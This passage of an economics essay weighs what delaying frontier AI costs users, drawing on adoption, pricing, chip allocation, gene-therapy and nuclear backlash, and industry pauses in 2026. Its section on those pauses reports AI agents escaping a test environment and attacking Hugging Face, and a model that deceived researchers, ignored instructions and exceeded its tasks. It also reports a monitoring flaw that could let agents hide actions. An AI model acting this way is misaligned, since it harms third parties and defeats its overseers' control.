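Security risk may also lead a firm to turn down a better model that is already on sale. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), a more capable AI makes a firm more productive, but the firm also gives it access to more data and more authority to act, so an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage. The firm can spend more on security, but at some point the extra spending and the remaining risk outweigh the benefit of the better model.

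Choi compares firms in four industries that could each replace an older system of capability 0.5 with a newer one of capability 2. He bases the severity of a breach on IBM's figures for the cost of breaches in each industry. The last column shows the minimum capability, calculated from his formulas, at which a firm would accept a new system.

| Industry | Severity of a breach | Firm's value with the older system | With the newer system | Capability needed to justify upgrading |
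|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.30 | 3.42 | any improvement |
| Industrial | 1.14 | 1.86 | 1.96 | 1.8 |
| Finance | 1.25 | 1.76 | 1.69 | 2.2 |
| Healthcare | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 4.5 |

The bank and the hospital both keep the older system, so neither would lose anything if the newer one arrived a year late. The hospital would reject every upgrade until it could get a system nine times as capable as its old one, and it would lose a full year if that system came a year late. Delaying the intermediate systems by several years wouldn't harm the hospital, as long as that didn't also delay the one it was waiting for.

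The hospital could also make its own systems safer by limiting what the AI can reach. If this reduced the damage from a breach by 40%, the hospital would accept the newer system immediately. Limiting access doesn't require a better model. Choi's effect disappears if firms can give a more capable AI no more access than the old one had.

Choi acknowledges that no dataset records whether firms give more capable systems more authority, and he uses the industry figures only to illustrate his model. Some evidence suggests that firms are less careful than his theory assumes. He cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. These organisations have the security problem Choi describes, but they have deployed the agents anyway.

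Healthcare, where breaches cost most, has kept pace with the national rate in its overall use of AI. According to Kent Applied's figures, the share of health and social care businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% by early October 2026, slightly above the national figure both times. That doesn't refute Choi, because a hospital that keeps an older model still counts as a user, and one that uses AI only to draft letters takes little risk. To test his theory, researchers would need to know which models firms use and what firms allow those models to do.

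### Models that need less reorganisation

Tewari and Choi both show how progress could slow adoption, but in Tewari's main model, deployment costs don't change as AI improves. Those costs would fall if better AI is easier to fit into a firm, as Patel's argument about hiring implies.

Solar power suggests how much adoption can depend on improvements to the technology itself. Fink and colleagues find an average lag of 56 years between the invention of the silicon solar cell in 1954 and its adoption. For most of that time, panels were far too expensive to compete with other sources of electricity, and their price fell by more than 99% from the mid-1970s to 2020. The long lag reflects the time it took to make panels competitive, rather than the time people took to get used to a finished product. If engineers had improved the panels more slowly, adoption would almost certainly have come later,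 so a long lag doesn't show that the pace of technical progress is unimportant.

The same could be true of AI. Firms that say they are not ready might be ready for a model that made fewer mistakes. Executives spend few hours with AI, but we can't tell from that whether they lack the habit or have found that it doesn't help them much.

Suppose a firm starts reorganising around today's models now and needs eight years to finish. A much better model is due in year 3, and the firm could adopt it in two years, regardless of any earlier reorganising. If it switched to the new model, it would finish in year 5.

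| Better model arrives | Firm finishes | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| year 3 | year 5 | none |
| year 4 | year 6 | 1 year |
| year 6 | year 8 | 3 years |
| year 9 | year 8 | 3 years |

In this case a delay at the frontier postpones the benefit by the length of the delay, but by no more than three years, because by then the firm has finished the slow way. By contrast, when late clinics held up the drug, only a long delay did any harm.

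The three-year limit holds only if the firm keeps reorganising. If it stops because it expects the easier model in year 3, but the model doesn't arrive until year 9, the firm finishes in year 11 and loses six years.

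## Whether frontier work makes existing models cheaper or takes their chips

Many people never use a frontier model because they can't afford one or don't need its extra capabilities. Frontier development can help them by making older capabilities cheaper. It can also leave them worse off, because developers train and test new models on chips that could otherwise run existing models for customers.

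### How an expensive capability becomes cheap

A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model keeps much of the large one's skill and costs far less to run. Better designs also reduce costs. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its parts to process each token, the fragment of text by which developers usually charge. Rivals also push prices down when they publish a model's weights. Any company with enough chips can then sell access to the model, so nobody can charge much more than it costs to run.

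These rivals are close behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer gaps for some skills, with six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

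OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, Sol nearly matches Astra at coding, operating a computer and professional work, at a fifth of the price per token. This is OpenAI's claim about its own product, and Astra still leads on some tests. The price comparison doesn't show how much Sol depended on Astra. If OpenAI made Sol by distilling Astra, a delay to Astra would have delayed Sol by about as much. If Sol came from better methods, OpenAI might have released it on the same day even if Astra had been delayed.

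### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI has found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. In September 2026, it estimated the fall at a factor of 13 per year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT FutureTech, calculates the cost of running each model on a whole test by multiplying the price of tokens by the number used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year among the models that offered the best value. Across all models, the fall was smaller by almost half.

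An index of the whole market shows a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiles about 21,000 posted prices and uses test scores to estimate each model's capability. It finds that the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the test scores give 29% to 59%. The index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

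The results differ partly because Epoch AI and the MIT group track a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu includes models that such a buyer would ignore. This can't explain the whole difference, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025, and it fell by only 37% a year. The studies cover different months and levels of capability, and nobody has fully reconciled them.

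A lower price per token may not make a job cheaper, because newer models often "think" for longer. If tokens cost half as much and a model uses three times as many, the job costs 50% more. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, but its cost per task on one test of scientific work was 23% of Astra's ($5.47 against $23.80), according to OpenAI figures reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. On a test of computer use, Sol's cost per task was about a seventh of Astra's.

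After adjusting for capability, Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. This isn't strong evidence against a fall, because Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to assume that each model had used the same number in earlier months. The MIT study did count tokens and still found a steep decline in price.

The newest capabilities have meanwhile become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that running the leading models on these tests cost between 3 and 18 times more each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, improved about half as fast when the researchers held the cost fixed. Someone on a fixed budget therefore gets less from a year of frontier progress than the record scores suggest, at least at first.

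### If the frontier stood still

Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the causes of falling prices. They assume that open-weight models sell for little more than they cost to run, so they attribute the faster fall in closed-model prices to growing competition. After dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the improvement in hardware, they credit the remaining threefold annual fall to better methods. However, their definition of methods is broad enough to include distillation, which would eventually run out of better models to copy without new frontier models.

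New models look more important in Zhu's data. A model already on sale became only about 7% cheaper per year. The index fell mostly in steps as new models arrived, and two months account for half of its decline.

But many of the models behind those steps were small. GPT-5 nano accounts for 43% of the fall in September 2025, and GPT-4.1 nano for 66% of the fall in May. A pause on all new training would have stopped these models too. A limit on only the largest training runs might have allowed them, unless OpenAI needed its larger models to make them.

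The 7% probably understates how far the prices of existing models would fall during a pause. A developer about to replace a model has little reason to discount it, but if no replacement were coming, price would be one of the few ways left to win customers. The three largest laboratories were already competing on price in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. But some of that competition came with new models. Forkast reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, it made a 75% cut to the price of rereading text the model had already processed and left its main prices unchanged.

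Prices would therefore keep falling after the frontier stopped, but probably not at the same rate for long. At their present pace, open-weight developers would need perhaps four to seven months to match the last closed models, and smaller models would go on catching up for some time after that. The MIT study suggests that the fall would then slow. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. Cheap models had been able to reach the lowest range for longer, so there was less left to save. Today's newest capabilities would gradually reach the same point.

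Delaying a model that doesn't exist yet affects people differently depending on what they can pay. Suppose the model would cost $100 per task at release, and the cost would then fall tenfold a year. Suppose also that better methods and hardware, which work on any model, would reduce its cost fourfold a year even before it exists. That fourfold reduction roughly combines the threefold gain from methods with a 30% yearly improvement in the cost-effectiveness of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the model were released a year late, it would then start at $25 per task.

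| What a user can pay per task | Can use it if the model is on time | Can use it if it is a year late | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | at once | month 12 | 12 months |
| $50 | month 3.6 | month 12 | 8.4 months |
| $10 | month 12 | month 16.8 | 4.8 months |
| $1 | month 24 | month 28.8 | 4.8 months |

The drug company that would have paid $100 loses the full year, but a clinic that has to wait for a price of $10 loses less than five months. If costs fall by a factor g each year after release, and by a factor h each year whether or not the model has been released, then the pass-through (the share of the delay that reaches a buyer still waiting for a lower price) is 1 − log h / log g. The result depends heavily on h. If a halt at the frontier also stopped progress in methods, and only hardware kept improving, the clinic would lose 10.6 months.

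### Chips for research or for customers

Developers need many of their chips for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and training. In 2024, research and training had taken the larger share, and more of that went to experiments than to the final training of released models. Gan's figure of 73% for spending on things other than paying customers, taken from another company's accounts, suggests that the research share can be even higher.

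If OpenAI had moved all of its research chips to serving users at the end of 2025, it would have doubled the computing power available to them. But its total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, users would have reached the same level about six months later, even with research still taking half.

The effect on the world's supply would be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used less than half of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the other four split their computing power as OpenAI did, frontier research took less than a quarter of the world's total. The rest went to other work, such as running recommendation systems and other companies' models.

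Taking chips away from research would also lose some of the efficiency gains that research produces. In a simple example, customers who are happy with today's capability and only want more of it could have all of a company's chips now, or half of them while research triples the service each chip provides every year. With half the chips, they would get less service for the first seven or eight months and more after that, making up the shortfall by about month 14. This example exaggerates the case for frontier research, because universities and smaller companies would find some of those gains too, and a developer could study efficiency without building a more capable model. Even so, customers who don't want a better model might want the research to continue because of the efficiency gains.

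Customers felt the shortage of chips in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interview with the policy researcher Lennart Heim, describes developers who saw usage limits and blocked third-party tools as signs of a shortage. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, a press article reposted without its source, reports that Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours, and that OpenAI's finance chief said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked computing power. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The rise in rental prices might help explain why Zhu's index stopped falling in the same months, though Zhu's study doesn't test this.

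The shortage showed signs of easing in August, when Cloutier and colleagues noticed companies handing out resets of their usage limits, which let customers continue after using up their allowance. But according to a November overview in Epoch AI's *Publications*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

Manufacturers can't quickly end such a shortage. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand, and its customers wanted more. New chips also need buildings and electricity. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. A chip moved from research to serving customers already has power and a place in a data centre, so it helps more in a shortage than a chip still on order.

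Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding chips faster than the world as a whole, which can't continue indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow theirs a third faster than the world total, which gives them about 80% within five years. As they approached that share, more frontier research would increasingly mean fewer chips for others.

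### What a pause would do to the supply of chips

Factories would keep making chips during a pause in training. Computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips are better suited to running models. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If frontier research stopped, customers would get this growth as well as the chips now used for research.

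Investors might buy fewer chips if they had to wait longer for better models to earn money. Epoch AI notes that rapid revenue growth has helped Anthropic and OpenAI secure more computing power. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and falling token prices worried some investors even without a pause. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) described cheaper tokens as a threat to the case for that spending.

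We can work out how large a fall in investment would cancel the gain to customers. We assume that half of the stock of computing power serves customers, and that without a pause the stock would triple each year, as it did in 2025. Tripling means that two thirds of the stock is less than a year old. If investors spend as much in the next year as in the last, on chips that give 30% more computing power per dollar, they add 87% to the stock. The table shows how much computing power customers have compared with the day the pause begins, if they also get every research chip.

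| What happens | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, and research keeps half | 3.0 times | 9.0 times |
| Pause, spending grows as before | 6.0 times | 18.0 times |
| Pause, spending stays flat | 3.7 times | 6.0 times |
| Pause, spending falls by half | 2.9 times | 4.0 times |
| Pause, nobody buys more chips | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

If spending falls by half during a one-year pause, customers end up with about as many chips as they would have had without the pause. After a two-year pause they have fewer, even if spending stays flat. This is because companies can move the research chips to customers only once, while each year of lower spending adds to the loss.

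Spending would probably fall less in a short pause, because many chips would already be on order. It would also fall less if customers kept buying everything existing models could produce, as they seemed willing to do in much of 2026. A pause with no end date would be harder to finance, though nobody has tested how investors would react to either kind.

The extra chips would also help developers catch up once the pause ended, as in Gan's models. One speaker on Epoch AI's podcast points out that methods also improve in the meantime, which makes a later training run faster still. A run that would take six months on a company's present chips would take six weeks if the company started a year later with four times as many. The model would be finished after 13.5 months instead of 6, so a twelve-month pause would delay it by 7.5 months.

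That is close to the best case. A developer can't always spread a run efficiently over four times as many chips, and it would probably prefer to use them for a larger model. Most research computing goes to experiments, and a company has to learn from one set of results before it can choose the next experiments. More chips could shorten each experiment, but the company would still have to run them in sequence. And if investment had fallen during the pause, the company wouldn't have four times as many chips.

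Catching up also doesn't give patients or customers back the months they went without. Later models, and whatever depends on them, still arrive late, but by less than a year. To catch up quickly, the company would have to take back some of the chips it had lent to customers or use most of its new chips for research.

### Withholding a finished model

When a developer withholds a finished model, outsiders can still look for a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory that has already built an AI useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can control access, give selected defenders a head start, or publish the weights with or without safeguards. Well-equipped attackers, such as state agencies, may steal the model or copy its answers, while scattered defenders, such as maintainers of small software projects, have fewer ways to get something as good.

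Commey assumes that each group's chance of finding an adequate substitute stays constant over time. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of still being without one after t years is e^(−λt). In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so if the model never becomes public, attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. After one year, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders still have no adequate substitute.

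If the laboratory publishes the weights after a year, people wait until they find a substitute or the year ends, whichever comes first. The average delay is (1 − e^(−λ))/λ years, which is 7.7 months for attackers and 8.6 months for defenders. Pass-through from withholding is therefore below 1 for both groups, but higher for defenders, who have fewer alternatives.

Commey's rates are illustrative, and ordinary users may often wait less. If an open-weight rival matches the withheld model within four to seven months, people who can run the rival lose only those months. If the whole industry were a year late, the rivals would be late too, and both groups would lose the full year.

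A company can also use a withheld model internally, as OpenAI did to produce its October mathematics results, or sell a different model instead. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol one day after abandoning the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had often ignored instructions in tests, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. Customers didn't get any abilities unique to the new Astra, but Sol gave them a cheaper way to do much of what the previous Astra could do.

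None of this settles whether a laboratory should publish a model's weights, which it can't recall if people misuse them. Commey finds that each of the four policies is best under some assumptions about misuse, safeguards and the speed of defenders. Publishing the weights also doesn't make a model usable everywhere at once. Kimi K3, Commey's example, needs so much computing power that a group can use it only once it can get the chips as well as the download.

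## Whether haste can itself set benefits back

If developers hurry and cause a serious accident, governments may suspend the technology, customers may stop trusting it, and legislators may write blunt rules that last for decades. Patients could then wait longer for treatments than if the developers had slowed down a little.

How long a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the backlash an accident would cause and on how much the delay lowers the chance of one. Suppose a delay of d years lowers the chance of an accident by Δ, and the accident would set benefits back by L years. Counting only the benefits, the delay is worthwhile if Δ × L is greater than d.

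| An accident would set benefits back by | Fall in risk that justifies a six-week delay | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 percentage points | 100 percentage points |
| 5 years | 2.3 points | 20 points |
| 20 years | 0.6 points | 5 points |

A short precaution can therefore be worthwhile even if it achieves little, but a year's pause is worthwhile only if it prevents many accidents or a very long backlash. The formula counts a year of backlash and a year of delay as equally harmful. Backlash could easily be worse, because a government that took existing models off the market would deprive people of help they already had, whereas a delay at the frontier only postpones improvements.

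### Gene therapy after 1999

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and drugs. In September 1999 he volunteered for a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers infused him with a weakened cold virus carrying a working copy of his faulty gene. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days later.

Haste seems to have contributed to Gelsinger's death. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had kept raising the dose after earlier patients had liver reactions serious enough to require halting the trial. They had also treated Gelsinger when his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit. Stopping to consult the FDA might have taken a few months.

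In January 2000 the FDA suspended all human trials at the university's gene therapy institute, and in May the university ended the institute's human research. A later settlement barred its director, James Wilson, from leading human trials until 2010. Elsewhere, regulators demanded closer monitoring and some sponsors halted trials using similar viruses, but the field never shut down. The *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s register lists almost 120 new trials worldwide in 1999 and about 95 in 2000, and the yearly total stayed near 100 for most of the decade. Investors also withdrew, though biotechnology shares crashed in the spring of 2000 partly for other reasons.

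China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, and the European Union approved its first gene therapy in 2012. The United States followed in 2017 with Kymriah, a CAR-T cancer treatment, and Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness.

Much of that 18-year gap arose because the science wasn't ready. In 1995, four years before Gelsinger died, a panel advising the National Institutes of Health concluded that no trial had clearly shown gene therapy to work. Doctors in Paris then gave working immune systems to children born without them, but in 2002 one of the children developed leukaemia, and others later did too. The virus used to deliver the treatment's gene had inserted it beside a gene that can cause cancer. In January 2003 the FDA suspended about 30 American trials of similar treatments. If the field had moved faster in 2000, doctors would have given this virus to more children.

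Luxturna's history gives a rough upper limit on the harm from the backlash. Researchers reported in 2001 that the approach had restored sight to dogs born blind. Human trials began in 2007, and regulators approved the treatment in 2017. Safety tests, trials and review take nine years at the typical drug durations used earlier, so Luxturna took about seven and a half years longer than usual. Some of the extra time must have gone into learning to manufacture an unfamiliar treatment and inject it under the retina. Meanwhile, Wilson's laboratory searched for gentler viruses. One of those it found, AAV9, now delivers the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants.

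A few months' caution in Gelsinger's trial would probably have been worthwhile even if the true setback was much shorter. With a setback of seven and a half years, a three-month halt would have been worthwhile if it lowered the risk of such a death by just over three percentage points. A pause of several years for the whole field is much harder to defend on these grounds. Researchers discovered the leukaemia risk by treating patients, so a long pause might only have postponed the discovery.

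Recovery can be much faster when patients already depend on a product. In July 2025 the drug company Sarepta stopped shipping its gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, at the FDA's request, after patients died of liver failure. About a week later the FDA let it resume shipments for patients who could still walk. AI already has hundreds of millions of users, so an accident might have to be very bad before governments took ordinary chatbots away.

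### Two lessons from nuclear power

Nuclear power suffered a deeper setback. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, US regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and reactors already under construction became slower and more expensive to finish. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, and Italy had closed all its reactors by 1990. Germany shut eight reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the last three in 2023.

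Some people conclude that the nuclear industry should have worked harder to prevent accidents. Others, including Amodei, think regulation or misplaced fear held nuclear power back. They can cite an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha that Germany's reactor closures led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution as coal plants ran more. Neither lesson explains the whole decline. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected.

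Both sides can agree that the reaction to accidents did a lot of harm, but they disagree about whether it would have been easier to prevent the accidents or to restrain the reaction. The Italian case also shows that a careful operator can suffer for someone else's accident. If one AI company slows down alone, it gives up revenue and may still face the backlash when a rival's model does harm. That is a reason for companies to slow down together, though doing so creates problems for customers.

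### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also caused incidents during tests. The developers themselves decided on most of the pauses that followed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer. In September, after another OpenAI model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI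 Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

| What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | until 28 August |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | several weeks |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

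The one clear loss to customers was GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had released it in October, customers would have had it for 17 to 47 days before GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it. In the meantime they kept GPT-6 Astra and got the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price for software developers was 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have come out sooner without the pauses.

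The cancelled model might also have been worth less to customers than they hoped. People expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). But in OpenAI's tests it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Customers would have had to supervise it closely, which would have reduced the gain. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the replacement follows users' directions more closely when it makes documents and spreadsheets (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

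The September pause also helped people outside OpenAI. During the pause, the company let teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. This revealed a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web, whose maintainers have since released a fix, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

It is harder to know whether the pauses prevented an accident. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another evaluation group, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. It is too early to know what customers will lose from Anthropic's longer delays to its next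 model's pre-training and to general releases.

The year's events have tested only a mild version of the backlash argument. The incidents were embarrassing and did some damage, but they didn't kill anyone, and President Trump dismissed the fears instead of ordering a general halt. The nearest thing to a blunt government measure came in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, when the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable, apparently through export controls. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who favours a pause, thought the reasons were bad but welcomed the restriction in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable* because it showed that a government could stop an AI model. The restriction didn't end that line of models, since Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, but the precedent should worry anyone who expects governments to use such powers badly.

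### Distrust and use

Many people who use AI don't trust it. A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In a Pew Research Center survey the same year, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021.

So far, distrust hasn't stopped adoption. American adults used AI more while these worries were growing. The share of US firms using it also rose between May and October 2026, a period that includes the attack on Hugging Face. Someone can use a chatbot to draft a letter without trusting it much, because mistakes are easy to spot. A patient whose scan only an AI will read needs to trust it much more, and surveys of general use provide little evidence about such cases.

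Distrust may affect how people vote more than what they use. Italians went on using electricity after Chernobyl but voted against nuclear power. Similarly, after an AI accident, people could keep using AI every day while supporting strict rules, particularly if they expected to keep the chatbots they already had.

### Subscribers and smaller rivals

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this reduces what subscribers get for their money. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the country.

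The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety but object to companies arranging the slowdown privately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October, Koenig (2026) reported in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. A federal judge has since refused to separate SpaceXAI from the others, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling doesn't settle whether there was an illegal agreement or whether subscribers lost anything.

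A late release affects subscribers more directly than most people, because many can use a new model the day it comes out. If a model would make a $20 monthly subscription worth 10% more, getting it a month late costs the subscriber $2. For ten million subscribers, that is $20 million, but someone would have to show that the alleged agreement caused the delay. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests, and it released two other models within ten weeks of the alleged agreement.

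Smaller AI companies fear a more lasting effect from an industry-wide freeze. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, thinks his institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. He told NPR, in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that after a freeze the company with the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere made a similar complaint, and Alvaro Bedoya, a former federal competition official, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Customers might then pay more for existing models while they wait for new ones.

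Whether this happens depends on what the companies freeze. If every company had to stop where it was, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind. If the rule only barred companies from going beyond today's best models, the institute could catch up in about six months at its present pace, and customers would have more suppliers. The institute would still have fewer chips and customers than the leaders, but its model would no longer be worse. Smaller companies have a commercial interest in opposing any slowdown, and the leaders have one in keeping their position.

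### Delays that outlast their reason

A pause may be easier to start than to end. An accident is much more visible than a late drug, as the El Espectador column noted, so an official may lose their job for ending a pause too early but probably not for ending it too late.

Even a small chance that a pause will last much longer than planned can add a lot to the expected delay. Suppose a government plans a one-year pause that has a one-in-twenty chance of lasting 30 years longer than planned. That chance adds a year and a half to the expected delay, for a total of two and a half years. If an accident would set benefits back by 20 years, the pause would have to lower the risk of an accident by 12.5 percentage points, instead of five, to make up for the delay.

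Rules can also remain in force after the problem they were meant to solve has gone. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so it also applied to quieter designs, and no president ordered regulators to repeal it until 2025.

AI rules could spread to ordinary uses in a similar way. Suppose a law requires a slow approval process for any model more capable than today's best. At first it covers a handful of expensive models. But if the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 13 a year, as Epoch AI estimated in September, a task that costs $100 with a model just above the limit will cost about 60 cents two years later. The law would then cover cheap products that schools and small clinics want to buy. Regulators could avoid this by raising the limit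 as they learn which capabilities are safe, if someone has the authority and the motive to raise it.

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in November 2026 that a pause in AI development is unlikely to be permanent. The best historical support for that view comes from biology. In 1974 leading scientists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which the National Institutes of Health relaxed over the following years. By 1982 patients could get human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

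OpenAI's pauses of 2026 were even shorter. But OpenAI and the biologists of 1974 had strong reasons to restart their own work and could decide for themselves when it was safe enough. The people who decide when to end a government pause might gain nothing from ending it. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants the United States and China to stop training and releasing new models until both can ensure that leading AI cannot escape human control. If nobody could agree on how to prove that, the freeze might last many years without anyone choosing to make it permanent.

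A fixed end date would lower that risk, because supporters would have to win the argument again to extend the pause. But it would also let companies restart on schedule even if they hadn't fixed the safety problem, and an accident soon afterwards could cause the backlash the pause was meant to prevent.
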